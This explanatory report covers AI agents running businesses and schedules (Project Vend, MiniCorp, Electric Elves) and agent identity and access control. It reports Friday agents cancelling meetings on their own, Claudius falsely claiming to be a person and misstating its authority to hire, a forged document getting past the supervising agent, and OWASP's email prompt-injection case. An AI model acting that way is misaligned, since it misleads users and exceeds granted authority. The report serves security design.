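MiniCorp's chief executive rejected some kinds of proposal much more often than others.

| Type of work | Pieces of work | Proposals rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replenishment and logistics | 11,610 | 29% |
| Advertising and pricing | 4,445 | 25% |
| Customer service | 1,936 | 20% |
| Supplier management | 534 | 19% |
| Reporting and bookkeeping | 2,060 | 18% |
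| Quality incidents | 5,891 | 13% |

The two highest rejection rates are for work that commits the company's cash or reduces its margins, while a hold on suspect stock spends nothing. No instruction told the chief executive to look harder at expensive proposals, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that it did so on its own judgment. That may be right, but the agents that buy stock and advertising may have made more bad proposals. The chief executive also turned down 18 percent of bookkeeping proposals, although bookkeeping spends little or nothing. The rates don't measure how many rejections were correct, so they can't show whether it was careful or was blocking good orders.

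In 2025, Anthropic began the first phase of an experiment in which a single agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office. The store had a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Claudius, which used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves.

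The shop run by the AI agent Claudius lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius was managed by a chief-executive agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of items given away halved. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the full price of a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it.

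The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened in spite of Seymour. One reason is that Seymour and Claudius used the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents also spent whole nights chatting and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence".

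Claudius sometimes mentioned the need for approval only after someone challenged it. It offered an employee a security officer job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire, Claudius answered that the chief executive would have to approve the hire anyway.

Wall Street Journal journalists found a more direct way around the manager when Anthropic let them test the system. According to the newspaper's report, which To Vima republished, a reporter gave Claudius forged board minutes suspending Seymour's approval powers. Claudius passed this on, and Seymour accepted it. A supervising agent's authority is fragile if anyone can remove it with a forged document.

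People at first approved the newspaper shop's orders, but Claudius was later allowed to spend up to $80 per purchase from a starting budget of $1,000. The purchase cap could not stop Claudius from giving away almost everything it had bought. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the report, puts the loss at more than $1,000.

Anthropic got more benefit from procedures than from the manager. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them to a customer. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom goods such as T-shirts and hats. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because the two agents had clearly different jobs. It may also have worked because many of those goods sold at a decent profit.

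Project Vend was not a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much any one change helped. During the same period, Anthropic moved to newer models, improved the instructions, gave Claudius customer records and made it easier to see what each item had cost. Employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts. The approvals and the onion contract do show, however, that the added manager did not provide independent judgment.

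People also did more of the work than some accounts suggest. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as an agent running a business with no human input, and reports that AI-run stores and cafes followed within a year. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop, Claudius could not pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. Employees also delivered the goods and helped the agents get out of awkward deals.

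### Memory and long-term goals

An agent in a permanent job needs to remember what it learned last month. The shop's full history was too long for Claudius to process at once, so it kept notes, but these did not reliably help it learn. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

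Agents can also behave more strangely during long runs. Claudius once invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, then claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. Anthropic never worked out exactly what triggered this. Andon Labs has seen similar trouble elsewhere. A Latent Space interview with its founders covers an incident in which Claude tried to call the FBI over a fee of $2 a day.

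TaskWeave keeps a shared memory instead of relying on each agent's notes. It stores every result with a record of which agent produced it, which tools that agent used and which earlier results it drew on. Before an agent starts a subtask, the system looks up what the agent needs. The most heavily used entry was research on search keywords, which 103 other tasks relied on.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that structured memory is key to keeping such an organization coherent. They did not run the company without it, arguing that the system's parts depend too closely on one another to remove just one. The experiment therefore shows that agents reused past work, but not how much worse they would have done without structured memory.

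Agents in permanent roles can also develop working methods that nobody gave them. In MiniCorp, the agent that managed product listings studied which searches led to sales and began rewriting product titles to match. After it added mentions of fast charging and a phone model to a charger's title, weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 at the same price. The company was also advertising during that run, so the new title may not account for the whole increase.

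The agents were less willing to accept a loss now for later sales. Zeng and colleagues ran the company twice from the same starting point. In one run, they told the chief executive and the advertising and finance agents to tolerate early advertising losses while the company learned about its market. The company spent about $1,700 on advertising over 26 weeks and took in about $31,000. In the other run, without this guidance, it spent about $50 and took in less than $200.

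After advertising costs, the guided company had a gross profit of $1,913 and the other had a loss of $7. New products start with a low search ranking because they have no sales history, and a company that won't pay for early visibility may never build one up. But each version ran only once, and the profit figures leave out refunds, written-off stock and overheads, which could have wiped out the guided company's gain.

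## How do agents schedule people's time?

To schedule a meeting, an agent needs to know when people are free and how much they would mind each possible time, and most of that information is in other people's calendars. Computer scientists have a standard mathematical form for this problem. A meeting can also go wrong after everyone has agreed on a time, because somebody may be late and unreachable. A research group in California ran into this in 2000, when its members let software assistants reschedule their meetings.

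### Finding a time that suits everyone

Researchers can treat meeting scheduling as *distributed constraint optimization*. Each agent controls one or more variables, such as the time its user will attend a meeting, and each variable has a finite list of possible values. Combinations of values carry penalties, and the agents exchange messages and set their own variables to minimize the total penalty.

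Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to meet on Thursday, and there are four possible slots. Each person's agent has a score for how inconvenient each slot would be for that person, with 0 meaning no inconvenience.

| | 9:00 | 11:00 | 14:00 | 16:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 0 | 2 | Unavailable |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 5 | Impossible |

Three variables with four values each give 64 combinations. In 60 of them, at least one person turns up at a different time from the others, so the agents give those combinations a prohibitive penalty. The other four are the columns of the table. The agents should choose 14:00, although it is nobody's first choice.

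Scheduling one meeting this way is easy, but calendars contain many meetings that affect one another. A person with five meetings to place in a 40-hour week has about 100 million possible combinations, even before accounting for anyone else's calendar. Some algorithms need few messages but exchange tables that can grow exponentially, while others need little memory but may send an exponential number of messages.

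The method also relies on agents reporting costs honestly. If Ana's agent claimed that 11:00 would cost her 8 and 14:00 would cost her 9, the totals would be 11 for 9:00 and 12 for each of the other two slots. Ana would get her favourite slot, 9:00, but the true cost to the group would more than double, from 5 to 11.

### What the agents reveal

The three agents can find the best slot without a central computer. Ana's agent sends her penalties for the four slots to Ben's agent, which adds Ben's and passes the totals (6, 5, 4 and "impossible") to Carla's agent. Carla's agent adds her penalties, picks 14:00 and sends the choice to the other two.

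Ben's agent has now seen all of Ana's costs. Carla's agent has seen only totals and the fact that at least one of Ana and Ben can't make 16:00. The result also reveals something about Carla's preferences. The agents would not have chosen 14:00 if she had preferred 11:00 by more than one point, so Ben's agent can rule that out.

If the agents had instead sent all the figures in the table to a central scheduler, Ana's colleagues would have learned only the time of the meeting. Distributing the computation therefore doesn't protect privacy by itself. Here it kept Ana's preferences from a central scheduler but revealed them to a colleague's agent, which she may like less.

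The agents could reveal less and accept a worse time. Ana's agent might offer 9:00 and ask only whether Ben and Carla are free. Both are, so the group meets at 9:00 at a total cost of 11, and Ben and Carla have each revealed one free hour. But if the agents do this for every meeting, they will gradually learn most of one another's calendars.

### Electric Elves

Electric Elves, a system of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, ran about 15 agents around the clock from June 2000 (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, *Electric Elves*, 2002). Nine of the agents, all called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, each represented one person. Others tracked flights or matched people with tasks.

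The Fridays mainly tracked whether people would make the meetings already in their calendars, rather than searching for free slots. Each Friday combined its user's calendar with signals from a GPS device, infrared sensors in the building and activity on the user's computer. If the user seemed too far away to arrive in time, the Friday could ask them by phone, handheld or desktop whether to delay the meeting, cancel it or let it go ahead without them. When a Friday delayed a meeting, it notified the other Fridays, which told their users.

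The assistants also ordered lunch by fax and postponed a visitor's meetings when the visitor's flight was late. In the auctions to choose a speaker for the weekly research meeting, each user's agent, called Friday, submitted a bid stating whether the user was able and willing to present.

Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues (2000), in an earlier paper also called *Electric Elves*, report that the trial began with five people, who used the system for two weeks with two handhelds and one positioning device between them. The group then extended the system to ten people.

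### Why the first version failed

The first version of Friday learned from its user. Whenever it had to make a decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It used these answers to build two decision trees, which are sets of branching rules. One tree determined what to do, and the other determined whether Friday should ask first.

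A Friday that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for the answer. Meanwhile, the other people arrived at the meeting room and wasted their time. The researchers therefore added a limit: after five minutes without a reply, Friday acted on its own. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe four of the failures that followed:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled his meeting with the division director, because it had drawn too general a rule from its examples.
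- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its five minutes ran out.
- Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

In the third case, Friday applied its rule correctly. Each five-minute delay looked harmless, but the rule didn't account for how annoying the whole series would be. Pynadath and colleagues suspected that Friday made the wrong cancellations because its learning method treated all mistakes alike, so cancelling the director's meeting counted as no worse an error than postponing it briefly.

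The fixed limit also suited some situations much better than others. Scerri and colleagues estimated that people took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their desktop screen, an hour to answer one on a handheld, and about two days to decide whether they wanted to give a presentation. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, the chance of getting one within five minutes is 63 percent at the desk, 8 percent on the handheld, and about 0.2 percent for the presentation. Friday was therefore very unlikely to get an answer from Tambe in time.

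Other calendar assistants were not designed to handle a user who fails to answer while other people are waiting. One of these, a 1999 prototype called LookOut, chose between acting, doing nothing and starting a dialogue with a user at a workstation.

### Deciding, asking and buying time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a *transfer-of-control strategy*. In this planned sequence, each step either gives the decision to a person or the agent itself, or changes the schedule to allow more time for the decision. A Friday might ask its user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, ask again, and then decide itself. The sequence ends as soon as anyone makes the decision.

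To compare sequences, the agent estimates the expected value of each one. Let *U*(*t*) be the value of the user's decision at time *t*, *A*(*t*) the value of the agent's own decision, and *W*(*t*) the cost of having kept everyone waiting until then. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *P*(*T*) the chance of a reply by time *T*. If the agent asks, waits until *T* and then decides alone, the expected value is

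∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*U*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *P*(*T*)] × [*A*(*T*) − *W*(*T*)].

The first part covers cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers those where the agent has to take over. Both *U* and *A* account for possible mistakes, so an agent that might wrongly cancel an important meeting has a low *A*.

A delay costs something at once but makes the next minutes of waiting cheaper. If the agent postpones the meeting by *d* minutes at time *s*, at a price of *c*, a later decision by the user is worth

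*U*(*t*) − *W*(*s*) − [*W*(*t* − *d*) − *W*(*s* − *d*)] − *c*.

The team has already lost *W*(*s*) by waiting before the delay. After a 15-minute delay at the start of a meeting, waiting does only as much harm as it would have done 15 minutes before the start.

In a simplified example, a decision is worth 40 if the user makes it and 15 if the agent does. Waiting for the user subtracts 2 if the reply comes within five minutes and 5 if it doesn't. A delay subtracts 3, but the next five minutes of waiting then subtract nothing. The agent can then ask again, with the same chance of a reply.

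| Sequence | User at a desk (63% chance of a reply) | User with a handheld (8% chance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide alone | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Ask, then decide | 27.6 | 12.2 |
| Ask, delay, ask again, then decide | 32.4 | 11.3 |

For the second row, with the user at the desk, the calculation is 0.63 × (40 − 2) + 0.37 × (15 − 5) = 27.6. Waiting is worthwhile there, and would be as long as the loss from the delay stayed below about 16. For the user with the handheld, the best of the three sequences is for the agent to decide alone, because the user probably wouldn't reply in another five minutes either. The agent would do better to ask that user an hour before the meeting, which raises the chance of a reply in time to 63 percent.

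According to Scerri and colleagues, an agent should take a decision back from the user when the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the user's better judgment. But if the cost of waiting rises at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, an agent that had good reason to ask at the start has equally good reason to keep waiting. The case for taking over is stronger when the cost accelerates, as it does when a roomful of people grows impatient.

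*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* also proves that no single number of delays is best for every situation. For random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, it reports that about 70 percent of the best sequences transferred the decision more than once. When waiting did very little harm, the agent usually did best to give the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When waiting did a lot of harm, the agent usually gave that decision-maker a short time to answer and then acted. Longer sequences were most useful when the harm from waiting was between these extremes.

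### How the new Friday worked

The researchers turned the model into a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states of a problem, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome and its value. Each meeting had about 2,800 states, based on factors such as the time, the user's location and any earlier delays. A standard algorithm worked out the best action in each state, so Friday could switch to a different action when its user left the office.

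Chalupsky and colleagues describe one of the resulting plans. Five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks an absent user what to do. If the user hasn't arrived by the start, Friday waits. If the user is still missing five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

The new version set a high penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting, so Friday would ask before cancelling one. The penalty also rose with each further delay of the same meeting, and the model did not allow a fourth delay.

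Users could give the agent Friday additional rules. Some users forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in situations where they knew they would always answer. Friday looked for the best plan that obeyed these rules, even if a forbidden action had a higher expected value. It also had to avoid any earlier action that might lead to a forbidden situation. Users supplied ten different rules, which removed 1,180 of 2,760 states from consideration.

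The rules expressed the user's authority more directly than the learned decision trees had. But Friday was certain to obey them only when its model of the situation was right. A rule about what to do when the user is in the office doesn't help if the sensors wrongly show the user somewhere else.

### What the sequences were worth

Scerri and colleagues also calculated the value of simple sequences for typical meetings. In the table, the user has to take an active part in the small meetings but not in the large ones. The last column gives the sequence the full system chose.

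| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide | Friday's sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Delay twice, ask, delay, decide |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, decide |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
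| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | Ask, decide |

Asking and then waiting indefinitely was by far the worst choice in every row, with values from −277 to about −2 × 10¹⁷. The exact size of these losses means very little, because it comes from the assumption that the penalty for waiting rises exponentially. The experience of people standing around in meeting rooms is better evidence for the same conclusion.

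Adding a delay after asking improved on the simpler sequence in only one of the six rows, and by just 0.15. On these figures, most of the benefit came from asking and then taking over at the right moment. The failed first version followed the same steps but used a five-minute limit for every decision. A five-minute limit works well if the agent's judgment is nearly as good as the user's, but badly if the user's is ten times better.

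The simple model matches the full system less well than Scerri and colleagues suggest. They call the match exact except for a slight discrepancy in the first row, but only after ignoring the delays that begin four of Friday's six sequences. The model assumes that users stay in one place, so it can't represent the benefit of waiting to see whether someone turns up. People invited to a large meeting would still have noticed two delays before Friday asked its user anything.

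### Seven months of use

Ten people in the group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* reports that the Friday agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled. Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own, but people still stepped in often.

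After the researchers replaced the first version, the Fridays never repeated the four serious mistakes. When they still made errors, they typically asked the user a few minutes too early. Group members also sent very few emails about being late, because the Fridays sent those emails for them.

That is encouraging, but the users included the paper's three authors, and users judged the decisions largely by whether they seemed sensible. There was no comparison group working without the assistants or with a simpler fix. A high penalty for cancellations and a cap on repeated delays might alone have prevented three of the four failures, all except the unwanted presentation.

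The presentation auctions were for a weekly meeting, and bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern, so the best sequence hardly changed. The researchers replaced the general program with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then chose a speaker. On logs of three past auctions, the short version closed bidding within a few hours of when the original did. In seven auctions, the system chose the speaker five times and a person chose twice, in exceptional circumstances such as a first-time visitor.

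Users also changed their behavior. Some began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others felt obliged to be punctual once Friday had told their colleagues they were coming, though they had found ordinary calendar reminders easy to dismiss.

### When the agents asked most often

Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for changing the schedule and counted how many of the 2,800 states led Friday, a scheduling agent, to ask its user. Friday asked in the most states when the penalty was moderate, not when it was highest.

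Friday can delay a meeting without asking its user if the delay would do almost no harm. If a delay would be very disruptive, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't make one, and it tells the others that its user won't attend. It is most uncertain between these extremes, so the user's answer is most useful there.

When the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday again asked more often at first and then less often. The reason for the drop was more worrying this time. When the penalty was very high, Friday acted alone to avoid the risk of getting no reply, even though its own judgment was poor. If the expected time to a reply grew long enough, it stopped asking altogether.

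These results count states in a calculated plan, many of which may never occur in a real meeting. They also depend on the values the researchers gave to people's time, and the plan changed sharply when they varied the value of holding a meeting without the user. Still, the results show that an agent can calculate that it should act alone in a case where its user would most want to be consulted. A user who disagrees needs a rule that the calculation cannot override, such as the ones in Electric Elves.

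The model also treats each decision separately, although each agent is less likely to get a prompt reply when several question the same person at once.

### Location and importance

Friday's decisions depended on surveillance. The Fridays published their users' locations on a web page with phone numbers and email links, so that colleagues could decide whether to call or email. Pynadath and colleagues knew this raised privacy issues but set them aside for the time being because only group members knew the page's address. Users later reported feeling they had less privacy. The credit card numbers for lunch orders were another concern.

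Location data made the assistants more useful because a user's location affected how likely they were to reply and to arrive on time. But Friday could have used this information without publishing it. To decide whether to delay a meeting, the other agents need a person's likely arrival time, and perhaps whether that person can answer a message, but not their exact location.

An agent's decisions can also reveal how much weight it gives each person. Friday's calculation included a value for its user's contribution to a meeting. If the assistants delay a meeting for a late director but start without a late student, attendees can infer that the director's contribution is valued more, even if the numbers are secret. The choice of time slot can also reveal these weights. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carla, the meeting would move from 14:00 to 11:00 if Ben's costs counted four times as much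 as the others'. Colleagues who see the schedule repeatedly favour Ben may work out that he has a higher weight.

A language-model agent can leak information in another way, because it writes its own messages. Friday chose from a few actions, such as asking, delaying or announcing that its user would not attend. A language model might explain that Ben can't make 16:00 because he has a job interview. A firm can reduce this risk by letting agents exchange only time slots and ratings of how inconvenient each slot is, although the ratings also reveal some information. Any test of such agents should therefore record what they disclosed as well as how good a time they found. Otherwise, an agent that settled on 14:00 by sending everyone Ana's full calendar would get a perfect score.

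## Whose permissions does an agent use?

In Electric Elves, each Friday agent worked for one person, so colleagues knew whose meetings it could move. An agent in a larger firm may take requests from dozens of people and use systems that belong to several departments. Each system checks the account or digital key behind a request before returning a record. The firm can let the agent use an employee's login, give it its own account, or issue a *delegated credential*, a digital key that lets the agent act for a named person or service within stated limits.

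### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose Nadia, a sales manager for a firm's northern region, uses an agent that writes reports from the customer database, and the agent exports 9,000 records. The *audit log* is the lasting record of who or what did, approved or refused each action. Its entry for this export depends on whose permissions the agent used.

| | What the log shows | If Nadia leaves | If Nadia changes job |
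| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowed login | Nadia exported the records | The agent stops when IT closes her account, though saved keys may still work | The agent gains and loses access along with her |
| Own account | The agent exported the records | The agent carries on, perhaps with nobody in charge of it | Nothing changes |
| Delegated credential | The agent exported the records for Nadia | The agent gets no new credentials in her name, and old ones lapse | New credentials reflect her new job |

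Borrowing a login is the quickest option to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, calls it a common pattern and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. If the export was a mistake, no one can tell from the log whether Nadia or the agent made it. An agent that runs on her laptop under her user account creates the same problem, even if she never gives it her password.

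If the agent has its own account, the log records the agent but not the person who made the request. The account also tends to need a lot of access. If 30 employees use the reporting agent, it has to be able to read whatever any of them might ask for, and a colleague in the southern region could use it to get northern records that he isn't allowed to open in the database himself. The arrangement suits work that nobody in particular requests, such as a nightly check of all invoices. Somebody still has to be responsible for that work, and Enterprise Security Tech quotes a call for every agent to have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access.

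A delegated credential names both Nadia and the agent. NIST favours giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that many of the companies that wrote to the agency also support separate agent identities, including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare. Okta has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells identity software.

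### How a delegated request works

Most delegated credentials build on OAuth, the standard behind the familiar screen on which a person allows an app to read their calendar. For Nadia's report, the process could go like this:

1. Nadia signs in to the company's identity service, which confirms who she is.
2. The reporting agent proves its own identity with a separate credential.
3. Nadia approves the agent's request for access, or a company rule approves it for her. An authorization server then issues an *access token*, a short piece of signed data.
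4. The token contains a *scope*, which sets out what the agent may do, such as "read invoices, northern region". It also names the system that may accept it and the time it expires, perhaps an hour later.
5. The agent presents the token with each request. The customer database checks the signature, scope and expiry time, then returns the records or refuses.
6. After an hour, the agent has to get a new token. The server can then check whether Nadia still manages northern sales.

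*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three tokens. One identifies Nadia, another identifies the agent, and a third, which Nadia signs, sets out what she has delegated. Before granting access, a service would check that the third token refers to valid versions of the other two.

A short expiry time matters because most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that firms often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who finds Nadia's one-hour token has at most an hour to use it, while a fixed key works until somebody cancels it. Some newer protocols tie the token to a secret that stays with its rightful holder, so a copied token is useless by itself.

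A scope often permits more than the person meant to allow. In the example from *Beyond OAuth*, a scope can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can specify the amount and the recipient. But if every call needs its own scope, the person again has to confirm each step.

### Passing work to a second agent

Suppose the reporting agent finds 300 overdue invoices and asks a second agent to chart them. The second agent doesn't need customers' names or the thousands of records about customers who pay on time.

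| | Nadia | Reporting agent | Chart agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records | 9,000 in the northern region | The same 9,000 | 300 overdue invoices |
| Details | Everything | Names, invoices and payments | Amounts and due dates |
| Actions | Read and change | Read | Read |
| Expires | When her job changes | After an hour | After ten minutes |

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines this kind of scoped delegation as giving the delegate access to only a subset of the delegator's permitted actions or resources. If *N*, *R* and *C* are the permissions of Nadia, the reporting agent and the chart agent, then *C* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *N*. A request from the chart agent for southern invoices should fail because the reporting agent had no such access to pass on.

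The reporting agent can get the narrower token through *token exchange*, in which it sends its own token to the authorization server and asks for a more limited one. Some other token formats let the agent add restrictions itself, and cryptography stops the chart agent from removing them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) matches token exchange to centrally managed systems and these other formats to decentralized networks. Token exchange is probably simpler for a single firm, which can record every exchange in one place.

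The token exchange standard has an optional field for the acting party, which can also list earlier ones, so *AIP* (2026) overstates its objection that the new token has no record of the original chain of delegation. But the record is reliable only if the server fills in the field correctly, and *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no widely deployed token format carries a chain that others can verify cryptographically. *AI Identity* also points out that systems lack a shared vocabulary for scopes. If the customer database calls a permission "invoices.read" and the charting service calls one "finance.basic", software can't tell which is narrower.

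Even a perfectly narrowed token limits only what the chart agent can fetch itself. The reporting agent can still read all 9,000 records and could paste them all into its message to the chart agent.

### Roles, attributes and least privilege

*Role-based access* attaches permissions to a job, such as northern sales manager, and gives them to whoever holds it. *Attribute-based access* grants or denies each request based on facts about the person, the agent, the record and the circumstances. For example, a rule might allow a request if the agent's task is reporting and the record comes from the manager's region.

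Roles are easy to review, but a firm with five regions, four departments and three levels of confidentiality could need 60 of them to cover every combination. An attribute-based system could check region, department and confidentiality directly, but it depends on accurate labels. A record filed under the wrong region would be visible to the wrong people.

Roles also fit agents badly because a role usually covers far more than one task. Nadia will never open most of her 9,000 records, but an agent with her role might read them all for one report. NIST expects broad access to be more dangerous with agents than with people because agents are fast and unpredictable. *Least privilege* is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires. To apply it, a firm could treat Nadia's role as the outer limit of the agent's access and use attributes of the task to narrow it further.

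NIST is still working out how to do this for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organizations, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The candidate standards include OAuth, an attribute-based standard called Next Generation Access Control, and SCIM, which creates, updates and revokes identities across systems. When an employee leaves, SCIM could help the firm find and close every account that their agents held.

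The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper used "AI". The centre has published a summary of the comments and still accepts new ones. It plans a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products, but for now firms have the older standards and a list of useful questions.

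### Four boundaries

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey research on what agents may reach and do. They follow an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a recipient outside the organization. It may need permission at four boundaries:

- *Resource access:* the assistant reads the records.
- *Scoped delegation:* it shares the draft with the reviewing agent.
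- *Disclosure to a hosted service:* it sends the records to an outside service for processing, if it doesn't process them locally.
- *External release:* it sends the finished report, which must meet the conditions on content, recipient and approval.

An agent that is allowed to use data in one system isn't automatically allowed to send it to another. Nadia's agent may be allowed to read an invoice but not to upload it to an outside analysis service, even if the service would only draw a chart and delete the file.

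Restrictions can also be lost when one system passes a permission to another, even if each system works correctly. In one of Zhou and Zhang's cases, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy records this accurately. The system then issues a credential that authorizes the agent to send mail but doesn't specify the recipient or content. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential and delivers the message. To prevent this, the firm must either have the mail service check the recipient and content or block the message before it gets there.

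### Why an approval can be out of date

The conditions under which someone approved a workflow can change before it finishes. Suppose Nadia approves her report on Friday for delivery to Alice, at a partner company, on Monday morning. By Monday, Alice may have left the partner, or the agent may have corrected a figure in the report after Nadia read it. The agent's token could still be valid in either case, because it shows only what the agent may do in general, not whether this delivery is still right.

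The firm can store the approval with the exact version of the report and the recipient's name, then check that both still match just before sending. It can also record which version of the permission the agent relied on and check that nobody has withdrawn it. For limits that several agents share, such as a budget, the system should reserve the amount in the same step as it checks the balance. That would have stopped the three purchasing agents described earlier from all spending the same money.

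Revoking permission has less effect the later it comes. It can stop the agent from reading more records, but it doesn't erase the ones the agent has already copied, and nobody can recall a report that has reached Alice. If the mail service stops responding while the agent is sending the report, revoking permission blocks a second attempt, but the firm may not know whether the first one went through.

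Ordinary software deals with this by giving both attempts the same identifier, so the service can recognize and discard a duplicate. But as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. If it rewrites the message or switches to another tool, the second attempt no longer matches the first. The agent should therefore check with the service what happened to the original request before trying anything else.

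### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that has legitimate access and is tricked into misusing it by someone who lacks that access. Agents are easy to trick this way because they read instructions and ordinary information both as text. Security specialists call it *indirect prompt injection* when someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a widely used list of security risks, gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a person's incoming email. Its developer chose a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP uses *excessive agency* for the weakness that makes such damage possible, whether the model was manipulated or simply made a mistake. It traces the weakness to three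 causes, each with its own remedy in the email case:

| Cause | In the email case | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive functionality | The tool can send mail as well as read it | Use a tool that only reads |
| Excessive permissions | The assistant's credential allows sending | Issue a read-only credential |
| Excessive autonomy | Nobody looks at a message before it goes | Have the user press "send" |

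The first two remedies work even if the model is completely deceived, but the third relies on the user reading the message. The reporting agent with its own account had excessive permissions in OWASP's sense, because it could read every region's records while acting for someone entitled to see only one region's.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in practitioners' view in OWASP's 2026 list. OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of recorded incidents for the list. Experts' worry and recorded harm don't always match, though. According to the magazine's headline, for example, prompt injection remains the biggest risk despite limited incidents.

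Delegated credentials don't prevent this kind of attack. If a planted instruction makes Nadia's agent export its 9,000 records, the agent uses a valid token and is correctly logged as acting for Nadia. Enterprise Security Tech describes government guidance on the same risk, in which compromised agents approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in the log. A narrow credential limits how much the attacker can get. If the planted instruction reached the chart agent instead, that agent could fetch at most 300 amounts and due dates.

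An agent needs the facts in the documents it reads, so it can't ignore them. Zhou and Zhang suggest deciding in advance which questions each source can be used to settle. If the agent already has permission to write to the partner's contact, a trusted directory can establish that the contact is Alice. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, that would be a new disclosure, which a document has no authority to approve. Limiting a source to "yes" or "no" doesn't help when the question is whether a report may leave the company, because the answer has to come from someone with the authority to release it.

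### Why the limits belong outside the model

In the duplicate-invoice example, a read-only account would stop a misled agent, but a written instruction might not, because the model reads planted text along with the firm's instructions and may follow the planted text instead. OWASP advises developers to handle authorization in the systems the agent calls, where every request should be checked against the firm's policy, rather than rely on the model to decide what it may do. The connectors that link agents to these systems can also apply their own limits.

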